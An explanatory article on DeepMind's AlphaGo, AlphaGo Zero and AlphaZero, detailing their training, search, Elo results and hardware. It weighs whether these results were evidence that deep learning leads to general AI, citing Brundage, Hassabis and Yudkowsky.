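# AlphaGo and AlphaZero as Evidence about Deep Learning's Path to General AI

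## The programs, their results and the question about generality

AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero are game-playing programs that DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory in London, made public between January 2016 and December 2017. AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional player at the full game of Go. AlphaGo Zero played better than AlphaGo and learned without any human games. AlphaZero used almost the same training procedure as AlphaGo Zero to learn chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go.

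All three programs use deep learning, the technique behind most of the progress in AI since the early 2010s. For this reason, people who worried about the risks of advanced AI paid close attention to the programs' results. Some thought the results showed that deep learning could eventually produce a machine with the general abilities of a person, while others thought they showed only that it was a very good way to play board games.

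### Why Go was hard for computers

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Stones don't move once placed, but a player who completely surrounds a group of enemy stones removes them from the board. The game involves no chance or hidden information.

A computer could in principle play such a game perfectly by following every possible line of play to its end, but there are far too many lines to follow. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, give the usual estimates of about 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game for chess, and about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game for Go. That works out to roughly 10^123 possible sequences of moves in chess and 10^360 in Go.

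Chess programs got around the problem by looking a limited number of moves ahead and then scoring the position with a formula. Experts tuned the formula by hand to count factors such as material and the safety of the king. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked this way. Nobody found a good enough formula for Go. Every stone is worth the same on its own, and whether a group of stones is strong or doomed may depend on a fight that ends a hundred moves later.

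From 2006 on, programmers used Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) to raise Go programs to the level of a strong amateur. MCTS chooses a move by exploring likely continuations and averaging their results. AlphaGo combined it with neural networks that suggest moves and evaluate positions. According to Silver and colleagues, AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions against its first professional opponent than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

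A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. To train one, engineers feed it examples and repeatedly adjust the weights so that its outputs get closer to the right answers. Deep learning means training networks that have many layers, each working on the output of the one before. The examples may come with labels. For AlphaGo's first stage of training, DeepMind used 30 million positions from an online Go server, each labelled with the move a skilled human had chosen.

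Reinforcement learning uses trial and reward instead of labels. The program acts and receives a score, and training makes the choices that led to good scores more likely. In Go, the reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In self-play, the program generates its trials by playing against itself and learns from those games. It always has an opponent of about its own strength, and it can play millions of games without a human taking part.

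### The match results

AlphaGo played its first professional opponent, the European champion Fan Hui, in London on 5–9 October 2015 and won 5–0. DeepMind announced the result in late January 2016, when the paper appeared in *Nature*. The press mostly left out a second set of five games, which the two played on the same days with much less thinking time. Fan Hui won two of those, so the October 2015 program was beatable, but the two sides had agreed in advance that only the formal games would decide the match.

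*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) covers the matches that followed. In March 2016 a stronger version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in Seoul. In January 2017 another version, AlphaGo Master, won 60 online games against top professionals and lost none. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world number one, 3–0. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) identifies the program that beat him as the Master version.

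AlphaGo Zero, the main subject of the October 2017 paper, started from random play and learned only by self-play. After three days of training, it won 100–0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days, and it beat AlphaGo Master 89–11.

AlphaZero followed within two months, in a preprint (a paper released before peer review) dated 5 December 2017. The preprint, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), reports matches of 100 games each, at one minute per move. Against Stockfish, a champion chess program, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Against Elmo, the champion shogi program, it won 90, drew 2 and lost 8. At Go, it won 60 games and lost 40 against the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. The peer-reviewed account,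 *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), appeared in *Science* on 7 December 2018.

### How Elo ratings work

Much of the argument about these programs concerns how large the jumps in strength were, and people usually measure those jumps in Elo points. An Elo rating is a number for a player's strength, and only differences between ratings mean anything. If a player's rating is d points above the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

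1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal ratings give 50%. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

As a worked case, take the 40-day AlphaGo Zero, with a rating of 5,185, and AlphaGo Master, with 4,858. The difference is 327 points. Dividing by 400 gives about 0.82, 10^(−0.82) is about 0.15, and 1/1.15 is about 0.87. The formula therefore predicts 87 wins in 100 games, and the actual match ended 89–11. That's a good fit, considering that the ratings came mainly from games at five seconds per move and the match allowed two hours per player. (Both Go papers print the formula with e in place of 10. This looks like a slip, since the 2016 paper equates a 230-point gap with a 79% chance of winning, and that only comes out right with 10.)

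The formula can also convert a match result into a rating gap. AlphaZero scored 64 points out of 100 against Stockfish without losing a game, which implies a lead of about 100 Elo. It lost eight games to Elmo but scored 91 out of 100, which implies a lead of about 400. So the unbeaten match, which sounds more decisive, was the narrower win by this measure, although Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws in top-level chess compress the scale.

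Ratings also let people compare players who never played each other. Katja Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, used such a comparison to date superhuman Go to 2017. Three games against Ke Jie are too few to prove that the May 2017 program was the better player. But AlphaGo Zero later beat that program in 89 games out of 100, which implies a rating lead of about 363 points. To match AlphaGo Zero, Ke Jie would have needed a lead that large over the program that had just beaten him, which is hard to believe.

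This reasoning assumes, as the Elo formula does, that strength adds up along a chain of opponents. That assumption is less reliable when programs mostly play related programs. Silver and colleagues warn in the AlphaGo Zero paper that self-play makes the ratings unrealistically high, and they included the games against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to tie the scale to human players.

### Who cared about this, and why

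Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system about as capable as people at nearly all mental tasks. Nobody had built one by 2016, and most AI researchers did not organise their work around the possibility, though a small community did.

The oldest organisation in this conversation was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky. MIRI's researchers argued that an AGI with the wrong goals could be catastrophic, and they worked on the mathematics of how an ideal agent should reason and choose. The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, funded research on AI risk and published commentary for a wider audience. OpenAI had opened in December 2015 with the stated aim of making advanced AI benefit everyone. OpenAI and DeepMind were both trying to build AGI, and both employed people to work on its safety. The economist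 Robin Hanson, the best-known critic within the conversation, took advanced AI seriously but had argued against Yudkowsky since a 2008 debate about how suddenly it would arrive.

Much of that disagreement was about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff might last days or months and leave no time to correct mistakes. A slow one would take years or decades and give governments, companies and researchers a chance to react to each stage.

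The route to AGI mattered to all of these people because it affected what they should work on. If deep learning needed only more computing power and some refinement, AGI might be fairly close, and safety researchers should study neural networks. If AGI depended on undiscovered ideas, there was more time, and techniques for controlling neural networks might be useless for controlling AGI. The route also affected who would build AGI first. A single powerful algorithm could put one laboratory far ahead, while a long accumulation of separate tools probably would not.

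### What would count as evidence

The question, then, is whether success at a few games raises the probability that deep learning leads to general systems, and by how much.

It helps to be strict about what "evidence" means. An observation supports one view over another only to the extent that the first view made the observation more likely. In probability theory this has an exact form:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the result if view A is true / probability of the result if view B is true)

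Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that deep learning leads to general systems (view A) and that it doesn't (view B). Suppose also, using made-up numbers, that a professional-level Go program by 2016 had a 60% chance if A is true and a 40% chance if B is true. The ratio of these chances is 1.5, so the result should raise the person's probability for A from 50% to 60%. If the chance under B had been only 10%, the ratio would be 6 and the probability for A should rise to 86%. If the chance was 10% under both views, the ratio would be 1 and the result should not change the person's belief, however surprising it was.

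Silver and colleagues describe the win over Fan Hui as a feat that people had thought was at least a decade away. If that's right, the win surprised people, but it doesn't follow that sceptics about deep learning were more surprised than believers. A sceptic could have thought all along that Go, with its fixed rules and clear winner, was exactly the sort of problem that enough computing power would solve.

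Another difficulty is that most people only say what a result means once they know it. Miles Brundage was an exception. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, an essay the Future of Life Institute published the day before the Lee Sedol match, he wrote that a win should increase confidence that deep reinforcement learning keeps improving with more hardware, and that a loss might mean it is less suited to some kinds of thinking. He would also raise his estimate of how general the methods were if self-play alone turned out to be enough, or if the same kind of networks reached superhuman level in other games. By the end of 2017, AlphaGo had won the match and both of these other results had happened.

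AlphaGo's win over Lee should not have changed Brundage's view much, because he already thought it had a very good chance. A loss should have changed it more. The later results are a better test, because in March 2016 he considered it too early to say whether self-play would be enough.

The matches are also not independent pieces of evidence, because the same laboratory built all the programs with closely related algorithms. Once AlphaGo Zero had worked, even a sceptic should have given AlphaZero decent odds in chess, though not certainty. Silver and colleagues point out that Go suits their type of network unusually well, because its rules are the same everywhere on the board and depend mostly on neighbouring points. In chess, a pawn moves differently on its starting rank and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. AlphaZero's success in chess therefore adds some evidence to the success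 in Go, and how much it adds depends on how likely the sceptic thought the procedure was to carry over.

### General methods and general systems

People in this debate use "general" for both training procedures and the systems they produce, which causes a lot of confusion. A general method is a training procedure that works on many tasks with little change, though each run may produce a system that does only one. A general system is a single trained system that does many different tasks and can take on new ones.

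AlphaZero is a clear case of a general method, at least within board games. DeepMind used the same network design and settings for chess, shogi and Go, except that it adjusted the amount of random exploration to the typical number of legal moves in each game. But it trained a separate copy of the program for each game, so the copy that beat Stockfish could only play chess.

The match results bear directly on whether one training procedure can master several games, but only indirectly on whether deep learning can produce AGI, a single system that does most of what people do. Brundage was already distinguishing these questions in March 2016. Using the first as evidence for the second requires arguing either that the procedure would also work when a single network has to learn a huge variety of tasks at once, or that mastering separate games takes some ability that general intelligence also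 needs. A person can accept every score in the DeepMind papers and reject both arguments.

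## How the programs learned, and what each version left out

Each new version of DeepMind's program needed less human knowledge of the game than the one before. The 2016 AlphaGo learned from human games and used features that engineers had written by hand. AlphaGo Zero used neither. AlphaZero also stopped using the symmetry of the Go board, which chess and shogi lack. All three were given the rules of the game and used a tree search. The case that the method is general depends largely on what the later versions could do without.

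### AlphaGo's networks

AlphaGo's policy network takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move. DeepMind first trained it to imitate the human moves from the Go server. Silver and colleagues report that the finished 13-layer network picked the human's move 57.0% of the time in positions that were not in its training data. The best earlier result from another group was 44.4%.

Part of the network's input consisted of hand-made features, which are facts about a position that engineers decide to compute, such as the number of empty points around a group of stones. These features improved accuracy only a little, since the network still reached 55.7% with just the stones and the recent moves as input. But small gains in accuracy led to large gains in playing strength, so the features may have mattered more than the small difference in accuracy suggests.

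DeepMind next used reinforcement learning to train a copy of the network, which played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Changing the opponent kept the network from adapting too closely to a single version. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the one that had only imitated people. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, even though Pachi ran 100,000 simulations per move and the network didn't look ahead.

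This stage was fairly cheap. A poster in *Paper discussion* (2016), a thread on a Go forum, quotes the figures from the paper: 10,000 batches of 128 games, in one day on 50 GPUs. That's 1.28 million games. (GPUs are graphics processors, which also happen to suit the arithmetic in neural networks.)

The value network outputs a single number that forecasts who will win. DeepMind first trained it on the human games, but the network memorised them. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same winner, so the 30 million positions contained only as many separate results as there were games, perhaps 200,000. The network's average squared error was 0.19 on the games in its training data and 0.37 on other games. DeepMind then had the improved policy network play 30 million games against itself, and trained the value network on one position from each. The two errors became 0.226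 and 0.234, so the network was no longer memorising much. Even the 2016 program therefore relied on self-play to judge positions, because there weren't enough human games.

AlphaGo also judged positions with rollouts, which play the game to its end very quickly and record who wins. The full policy network needed 3 milliseconds to choose a move, which was too slow for rollouts, so DeepMind trained a much simpler policy that needed 2 microseconds but matched the human move only 24.2% of the time. This rollout policy contained a lot of human knowledge, because DeepMind gave it hand-made features that encode common-sense rules of Go and set their weights using 8 million positions from human games.

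### How AlphaGo combined the networks with search

The search builds a tree. The current position is the root, each branch is a possible move, and the branches lead to further positions. To grow the tree, AlphaGo repeats the following steps, and each repetition counts as one simulation:

1. The program starts at the root and follows promising moves down the tree until it reaches a position it has not examined yet.
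2. The policy network gives a probability for each move from the new position.
3. The value network and a rollout each estimate who will win from there, and the program averages the two estimates.
4. The program adds the result to the running average of every move on the path it took.

When its search time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has visited most often. A high average from a few visits might be luck, but a move collects many visits only if it keeps looking good.

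Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo with parts removed. The version that gave equal weight to the value network and the rollouts won at least 95% of its games against versions that used other mixes. With the value network and no rollouts, AlphaGo was still stronger than every other Go program.

AlphaGo's developers also found that the search worked better with the policy network trained only to imitate people than with the stronger one trained through self-play. They attributed this to people considering a varied set of good moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best move. So the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui took its move suggestions from the network that imitated people, and self-play contributed through the value network.

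That program ran on many machines, with a total of 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 GPUs. A single-machine version with 48 processors and 8 GPUs lost 77% of its games against the larger one. For the match against Lee Sedol, DeepMind used bigger networks and switched to 48 TPUs (tensor processing units, chips that Google designed for neural networks). It also trained the value network on fast games that the whole program, including its search, had played against itself, and repeated this several times. Silver and colleagues describe that as a first step towards AlphaGo Zero.

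### AlphaGo Zero's single network

AlphaGo Zero has one network with two outputs: p, the probabilities for the possible moves, and v, a forecast of who will win. The input is a stack of 17 grids the size of the board. Eight grids show the current player's stones in the current position and the seven before it, eight show the opponent's stones in the same positions, and the last shows whose turn it is. The input includes earlier positions because Go forbids certain repetitions, which can't be detected from the current stones alone.

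AlphaGo Zero uses no hand-made features and no rollouts. Its search evaluates each new position using only v, the network's value estimate. During self-play, the program ran 1,600 simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds.

At each step down the tree, the program follows the move with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(ΣN) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here s is a position and a is a possible move from it. P(s,a) is the probability that the network gives the move before any search. N(s,a) is the number of simulations that have tried the move from this position, and ΣN is the sum of N over all moves from it. Q(s,a) is the network's average forecast for the positions reached through the move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The constant c controls how much the program explores.

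The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second adds a bonus for moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried.

Suppose c = 1 and the search has tried two moves. Move A has P = 0.6, N = 10 and Q = 0.50. Move B has P = 0.2, N = 2 and Q = 0.45. The remaining 0.2 of probability is spread thinly over unvisited moves, whose scores are too low to matter yet.

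| Visits so far | Score of A | Score of B | Next move to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 10, B 2 | 0.50 + 0.6 × √12 / 11 = 0.689 | 0.45 + 0.2 × √12 / 3 = 0.681 | A |
| A 11, B 2 | 0.50 + 0.6 × √13 / 12 = 0.680 | 0.45 + 0.2 × √13 / 3 = 0.690 | B |

The second row assumes that A's average stays at 0.50 after the extra visit. A's bonus has shrunk because A has one more visit, while B's has grown only because the total number of visits went up. The search will therefore always return to B eventually. If B then turns out to be better than the network predicted, its Q rises and it starts to collect most of the simulations. If it turns out to be worse, the search returns to it less and less often.

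### From visit counts to a training target

After a search, AlphaGo Zero has two sets of probabilities for the moves in a position. The network produces the first, p, without searching. The second, π, is the share of the search's visits that each move received. π is usually better because the search has examined what could happen after each move, so training uses π as the target and adjusts the network to bring p closer to it.

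To continue the example, suppose that after 1,600 simulations A has 480 visits, B has 960 and all other moves together have 160. The visit shares are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, while the network's probabilities were 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Training on this position makes the network give A a lower probability and B a much higher one. The next time a similar position comes up, the search will explore B earlier.

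The training procedure tries to minimise a single number, called the loss:

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term, (z − v)², is the squared error of the network's forecast v. Here z is the actual result of the game for the player whose turn it was, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the network forecast v = 0.4 and the player lost, the term is (−1 − 0.4)² = 1.96. If the player won, it is (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36.

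The second term concerns the moves. To compute π·log p, the program multiplies each move's visit share by the logarithm of the network's probability for that move and adds the results. With the minus sign, the term is small when the network gives high probability to the moves the search visited most. In the example, treating the other moves as a single move, the term is about 1.28. If p matched π exactly, it would be about 0.90, the lowest possible value for that target.

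In the last term, θ stands for all the network's weights and ‖θ‖² for the sum of their squares. This penalty keeps the weights small, which makes it harder for the network to memorise its training data. The c here is a different constant from the one in the search formula, and Silver and colleagues set it to 0.0001.

Neither target requires a human. The search produces π, and the rules of Go determine z.

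AlphaGo Zero repeated this cycle throughout its training. The best network so far played 25,000 games against itself, and training drew random positions from the most recent 500,000 games. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best one and replaced it if it won more than 55%. To keep the games varied, the program added random noise to the network's probabilities at the root of each search. For the first 30 moves of each game, it also chose each move at random in proportion to the visit shares.

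### What made AlphaGo Zero strong

AlphaGo Zero's first run produced 4.9 million games in three days, and the program overtook the version that beat Lee Sedol after 36 hours. The second run, with a network twice as deep, produced 29 million games in 40 days. Three hours into the first run, the program focused on capturing stones, much like a human beginner. It later found many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer some previously unknown ones. It was surprisingly late to learn the ladder, a long chain of forced captures that human beginners learn almost immediately.

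The program differed from earlier versions in several ways besides the absence of human data, so its strength can't be credited to that alone. Silver and colleagues compared network designs by training four networks on the same set of self-play games. Switching to a residual network, a design from image recognition that makes very deep networks easier to train, added over 600 Elo points. Merging the policy and value networks into one added about another 600.

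AlphaGo Master used the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept the hand-made features and the rollouts. It was 1,119 Elo points stronger than the version that beat Lee Sedol, and AlphaGo Zero added 327 more. So most of the improvement came while the human knowledge was still in place. AlphaGo Zero showed that this knowledge wasn't necessary.

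DeepMind also tested more directly whether human games helped, by training a network of the same design to imitate human players. It correctly predicted 54.3% of professionals' moves, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero's network. Learning from human games also gave it a faster start, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training.

Much of AlphaGo Zero's final strength came from searching during play. The network from the 40-day run had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without searching, and 5,185 when it searched. Without search, it was slightly weaker than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Fan Hui, which was rated 3,144. AlphaGo Zero needed both the learned network and the search to play superhuman Go, so describing it only as a neural network is incomplete.

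### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, published the same basic loop in May 2017, five months before the AlphaGo Zero paper. They named it expert iteration. The "expert" is a tree search, which is slow and strong, and the "apprentice" is a neural network, which is fast and weaker. Each round goes as follows:

1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce a set of positions.
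2. The expert searches each position and records which moves it prefers.
3. A new apprentice learns to imitate the expert's preferences.
4. The new apprentice guides the search, which makes the expert stronger for the next round.

They compare this to how people get better at a game. Careful study improves a player's intuition, which then helps the player choose which lines to study.

They tested the loop on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of stones. They used a small 9-by-9 board and measured the two halves of the loop separately. For the imitation half, they trained a network on the choices of a search that ran 10,000 simulations per move. Without looking ahead, the network was about as strong as the search, winning 87 of 162 games against it. For the improvement half, they used the network to guide a new search, which won 97%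 of its games against the old one. Doubling the number of simulations in the old search gave a win rate of only 56%.

Another experiment by Anthony and colleagues explains why AlphaGo Zero trains on visit shares instead of just the move the search chose. They trained one network on each kind of target. The two networks predicted the chosen move almost equally well, but the one trained on visit shares was about 50 Elo points stronger. When two moves are nearly equal, their visit shares are similar, so training doesn't penalise the network much for preferring the move the search didn't choose. Training can then focus on positions where the choice matters. Their final program, trained from scratch, beat MoHex 1.0, a former computer champion at Hex.

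The speed of learning depends on how much better the expert is than the apprentice, and on how well the next apprentice can copy it. If the search stops finding better moves than the network's first guess, the imitation step has nothing new to teach. In a board game, the search gets its advantage from being able to try out moves under the exact rules and from knowing for certain who won. A task without those features would need some other way of making the expert better than the apprentice. (The alignment researcher Paul Christiano later drew a parallel between this loop and his own proposal for training AI systems to do what people want.)

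### How AlphaZero covered chess and shogi

DeepMind adapted AlphaGo Zero's algorithm to chess and shogi mostly by removing parts of it. The main addition was a way of handling draws, which don't occur in Go under the rules AlphaGo Zero used. AlphaZero's network estimates the expected result, counting a draw as 0, whereas AlphaGo Zero's estimated the probability of winning.

Rotating or reflecting a Go board gives eight equivalent versions of every position. AlphaGo Zero used all eight as training examples, and its search evaluated positions in a randomly chosen orientation. AlphaZero did neither, because in chess pawns only move forward and castling differs between the two sides of the board. DeepMind also dropped the 400-game test for new networks. AlphaZero kept a single network, updated it continually and always used the latest version for self-play. It ran 800 simulations per move during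 training, half as many as AlphaGo Zero.

Silver and colleagues say in the *Science* paper that AlphaZero's 61% score against AlphaGo Zero at Go shows that a general approach can match one that exploits symmetry to get eight times as much data. This is true of the final strength, but AlphaZero had far more games to learn from. The AlphaGo Zero in that match had trained on 4.9 million games, while AlphaZero had trained on 21 million according to the preprint and 140 million according to the final paper. Both programs had the same number of training steps, but each of AlphaZero's steps used twice as many positions. The match therefore doesn't show that a program can do without symmetry and still need no extra training data.

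The final paper names two settings that differed slightly between the games, the exploration noise and the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Matthew Lai, a member of the AlphaZero team, wrote in *Alphazero news* (2018), a thread on a computer chess forum, that the learning rate started at 0.2 for chess and shogi and at 0.02 for Go.

The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it surprising that one architecture could handle three such different games, and describes AlphaZero as the first program that was both general and strong. Earlier programs for playing arbitrary games were much weaker than specialised ones.

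### Why there are three networks

According to the papers, AlphaZero used a separate network for each of its three games. In its blog post about the final paper, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), DeepMind nevertheless called the program "a single system that taught itself from scratch" to master all three.

A network built for one game can't simply play another, because even the sizes of the inputs and outputs differ. Go needs 17 input grids. Chess needs 119, because each side has six types of piece and the input must also include such things as castling rights. Shogi needs 362. The outputs cover 362 possible moves in Go (one for each of the 361 points, plus passing), 4,672 in chess and 11,259 in shogi, and none of the chess outputs can represent placing a stone.

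Engineers could get around this by designing a shared format for all the games and training one network on a mixture of them. None of the AlphaGo or AlphaZero papers reports such an experiment, so they don't show whether training on shogi would help a network already trained on chess or make it worse at chess.

### Hardware, training time and results

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero each played their matches on a single machine with four TPUs. Training took far more hardware. For AlphaZero, DeepMind used 5,000 first-generation TPUs to generate the self-play games and a smaller number of second-generation TPUs to train the network. That smaller number is 64 in the preprint by Silver and colleagues and 16 in the *Science* paper.

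| Program | Self-play games | Training time | Training hardware | Hardware in play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, Fan Hui version | 1.28 million for the policy network, 30 million for the value network | One day for the self-play stage of the policy network, one week for the value network | 50 GPUs | 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero, first run | 4.9 million | 3 days | 64 GPUs for the network, self-play hardware not stated | 4 TPUs |
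| AlphaGo Zero, second run | 29 million | 40 days | As in the first run | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 5,000 TPUs for self-play, 64 or 16 for the network | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | As for chess | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million (preprint) or 140 million (*Science*) | 34 hours (preprint) or 13 days (*Science*) | As for chess | 4 TPUs |

AlphaZero passed Stockfish's level after about four hours of training. This well-known figure is correct but easy to misread, because self-play ran on 5,000 TPUs. The full nine hours of chess training used 45,000 TPU-hours of self-play, which would have taken the four-TPU machine that played the matches about 15 months. Self-play for Go, using the figures in the final paper, would have taken that machine more than 44 years.

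The AlphaGo Zero paper doesn't report how many machines played the self-play games, but the scale can be estimated. In the lecture slides *AlphaZero Results*, McAllester (2020) multiplies the number of games by the thinking time and gets about eight years of thinking in three days, which requires roughly 1,000 searches running at once. With 150 moves per game, the calculation gives a little over nine years, so his estimate looks about right.

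The preprint and the final paper give different figures for AlphaZero's Go training. Yamashita (2019), in *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, asked on a computer Go mailing list whether the discrepancy was a typing error. In the preprint, AlphaZero overtook the Lee Sedol version after 8 hours and 165,000 training steps, a pace that gives 700,000 steps in 34 hours. In the final paper, it took 30 hours to complete 74,000 steps, and at that pace 700,000 steps take about 12 days. Each set of figures is roughly consistent with itself, so the discrepancy probably isn't a typing error, and DeepMind most likely trained the Go program again for the final paper. Either way, the claim that AlphaZero learned all three games within a day or so relies on the preprint.

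The final paper also replaced the results of the preprint's match, which chess players had complained about. ChessBase's *The full AlphaZero paper is published at long last* lists some of their objections, including the limit of one minute for every move and the difficulty of comparing TPUs with ordinary processors. The Chessprogramming wiki also mentions a possible hardware advantage for AlphaZero, but calls the result a tremendous achievement.

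For the new matches, Silver and colleagues gave each side three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and ran Stockfish on the same number of processor cores as in the computer chess championship. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew 839. That score of 57% implies a lead of about 52 Elo points, around half the lead implied by the preprint match. AlphaZero also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish and against one with a strong library of opening moves. In shogi, it won 91.2% of its games against Elmo.

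The hardware objection was never fully resolved, because the two programs run on different kinds of chip and no neutral machine exists to test them on. But AlphaZero beat Stockfish with a tenth of its opponent's thinking time, so a hardware advantage would have to be large to explain the result. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 60 million. Its network takes much longer to evaluate a position than Stockfish's formula does, but it makes up for this by choosing better positions to examine.

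### What DeepMind gave each version

DeepMind describes AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero as learning *tabula rasa*, or from a blank slate, but both papers also list the knowledge that the programs had. The most important item is the rules. The programs' search uses them to rule out illegal moves, to compute the exact position that follows each move, millions of times over, and to score finished games. The rules therefore give the programs a perfect simulator of the game. *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model* (2020) describes MuZero, a later DeepMind program that learned a model to plan with instead.

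The networks also have a structure that fits the grid of a board. Humans designed the tree search, so the programs did not have to learn it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus later based an argument on this kind of built-in structure.

DeepMind automatically tuned AlphaGo Zero's search settings on a preliminary run, and tuned them again before the 40-day run. For AlphaZero, it reused settings without tuning them separately for chess or shogi, which is good evidence that the method carries over. Still, DeepMind started from an algorithm it had spent years getting to work on Go.

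| | AlphaGo (2016) | AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) | AlphaZero (December 2017) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | Yes, for the policy network and the rollout policy | Yes, to start the training | No | No |
| Hand-made features | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rules of the game | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Network structure that fits a grid | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Board symmetries | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
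| Search | Tree search with rollouts | Tree search with rollouts | Tree search without rollouts | Tree search without rollouts |
| Tuned settings | Yes, including the mix of value network and rollouts | Not reported separately | Yes, tuned on Go | Mostly shared by all three games, with exploration noise and learning rate adjusted |

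## The view that the results showed a general power to learn

DeepMind used less and less human knowledge in its programs and presented this as progress towards machines that can learn many things, with Go as the test case. Several people outside the company reached similar conclusions, but their claims differed, and some are much easier to test than others.

### DeepMind's contrast with Deep Blue

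Brundage reports that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, compared AlphaGo with Deep Blue at the 2016 AAAI conference on AI, before the Lee Sedol match. Hassabis argued that AlphaGo was more general progress because its techniques were general-purpose. Deep Blue's hand-tuned chess knowledge was useless for anything else, whereas AlphaGo got most of its knowledge through training, which engineers can repeat on another task.

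Brundage thought AlphaGo's success reflected its designers' knowledge of Go as well as a general power to learn. The system still had some hand-made features. David Silver and Aja Huang, who led the work, knew a great deal about Go and computer Go, and their expertise guided the choice of networks and the order of the training stages. Brundage would have drawn a stronger conclusion if DeepMind had reached the same level simply by applying DQN, its existing algorithm for learning Atari video games, to Go.

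AlphaZero came much closer to that standard, because DeepMind took an algorithm developed for Go and applied it to chess. In the preprint, Silver and colleagues describe how Stockfish, the kind of program it replaced, scores a position with hand-made features for pawn structure, king safety, pairs of bishops and much else. Stockfish also uses a special search to resolve exchanges of pieces and several rules to decide which lines to skip. They argue that such programs can't be adapted to other problems without a lot of human effort. AlphaZero had none of this chess knowledge, yet during training it discovered the 12 most common human openings and played each of them frequently.

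AlphaZero's results are good evidence for a general method within board games. But in the preprint's abstract, DeepMind's team claims superhuman performance in "many challenging domains", which is too broad a description of three games that all have two players, fixed rules and no hidden information. The team also had some chess expertise. Matthew Lai, for example, had written his master's thesis on a chess program that used deep reinforcement learning. That expertise probably didn't matter much, though, since the team reused nearly all the settings across the three games.

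*Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from 2016, draws on a wider set of results to argue for generality. DeepMind had also used its technology to cut electricity costs in data centres by changing how they ran their cooling. The essay argues that DeepMind was making quick progress in many areas without designing a new system from scratch each time, so its algorithms must already be widely applicable. A note from January 2018 adds AlphaGo Zero to the examples. The strength of this argument depends on how much the cooling system and the Go programs had in common, beyond coming from the same company.

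### Yudkowsky's posts of 2016

Yudkowsky responded to the Fan Hui result in a Facebook post on 27 January 2016, which a commenter called user-inactivated copied in full on the discussion site Hubski. He wrote that people sometimes ask him what would be a sign that little time is left before advanced AI. He said that AlphaGo was such a sign, but that Deep Blue's win and robotic cars were not.

Yudkowsky's reasoning starts with how people play Go. The techniques that work in chess don't work in Go, and human masters rely heavily on intuition. He thought they could do this because the learning algorithm of the human cortex generalises well, and AlphaGo's networks seemed to be doing something similar. He saw an earlier sign of this in a single network design that researchers had trained to play many old computer games. Together, the two results suggested to him that neural networks might be starting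 to generalise as the cortex does.

He concluded that "human neural intelligence is not that complicated" and that current algorithms were touching on its foundations, but not that deep learning would itself be the final algorithm. If he was right, there would be less left to discover, so AGI could be fairly close even if deep learning turned out to be a dead end. He also took the result as evidence that AI can suddenly jump ahead of its trend, which matters for the argument about takeoff.

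Yudkowsky named a similar jump in machine programming as a possible next sign. He meant programs doing things that people had considered impossibly difficult for AI, not programming at human level.

On 14 September 2016, he wrote about AlphaGo again and stressed how crude its methods were. He was amazed that neural networks work at all, and compared AlphaGo's existence to a trillion spiders, each as clever as an earthworm, building nuclear weapons from tissue paper over 100,000 years. This fits well with the January argument. If such crude methods can master Go with enough GPUs, human-level ability may not require a very refined algorithm, and a better algorithm might achieve much more on the same hardware.

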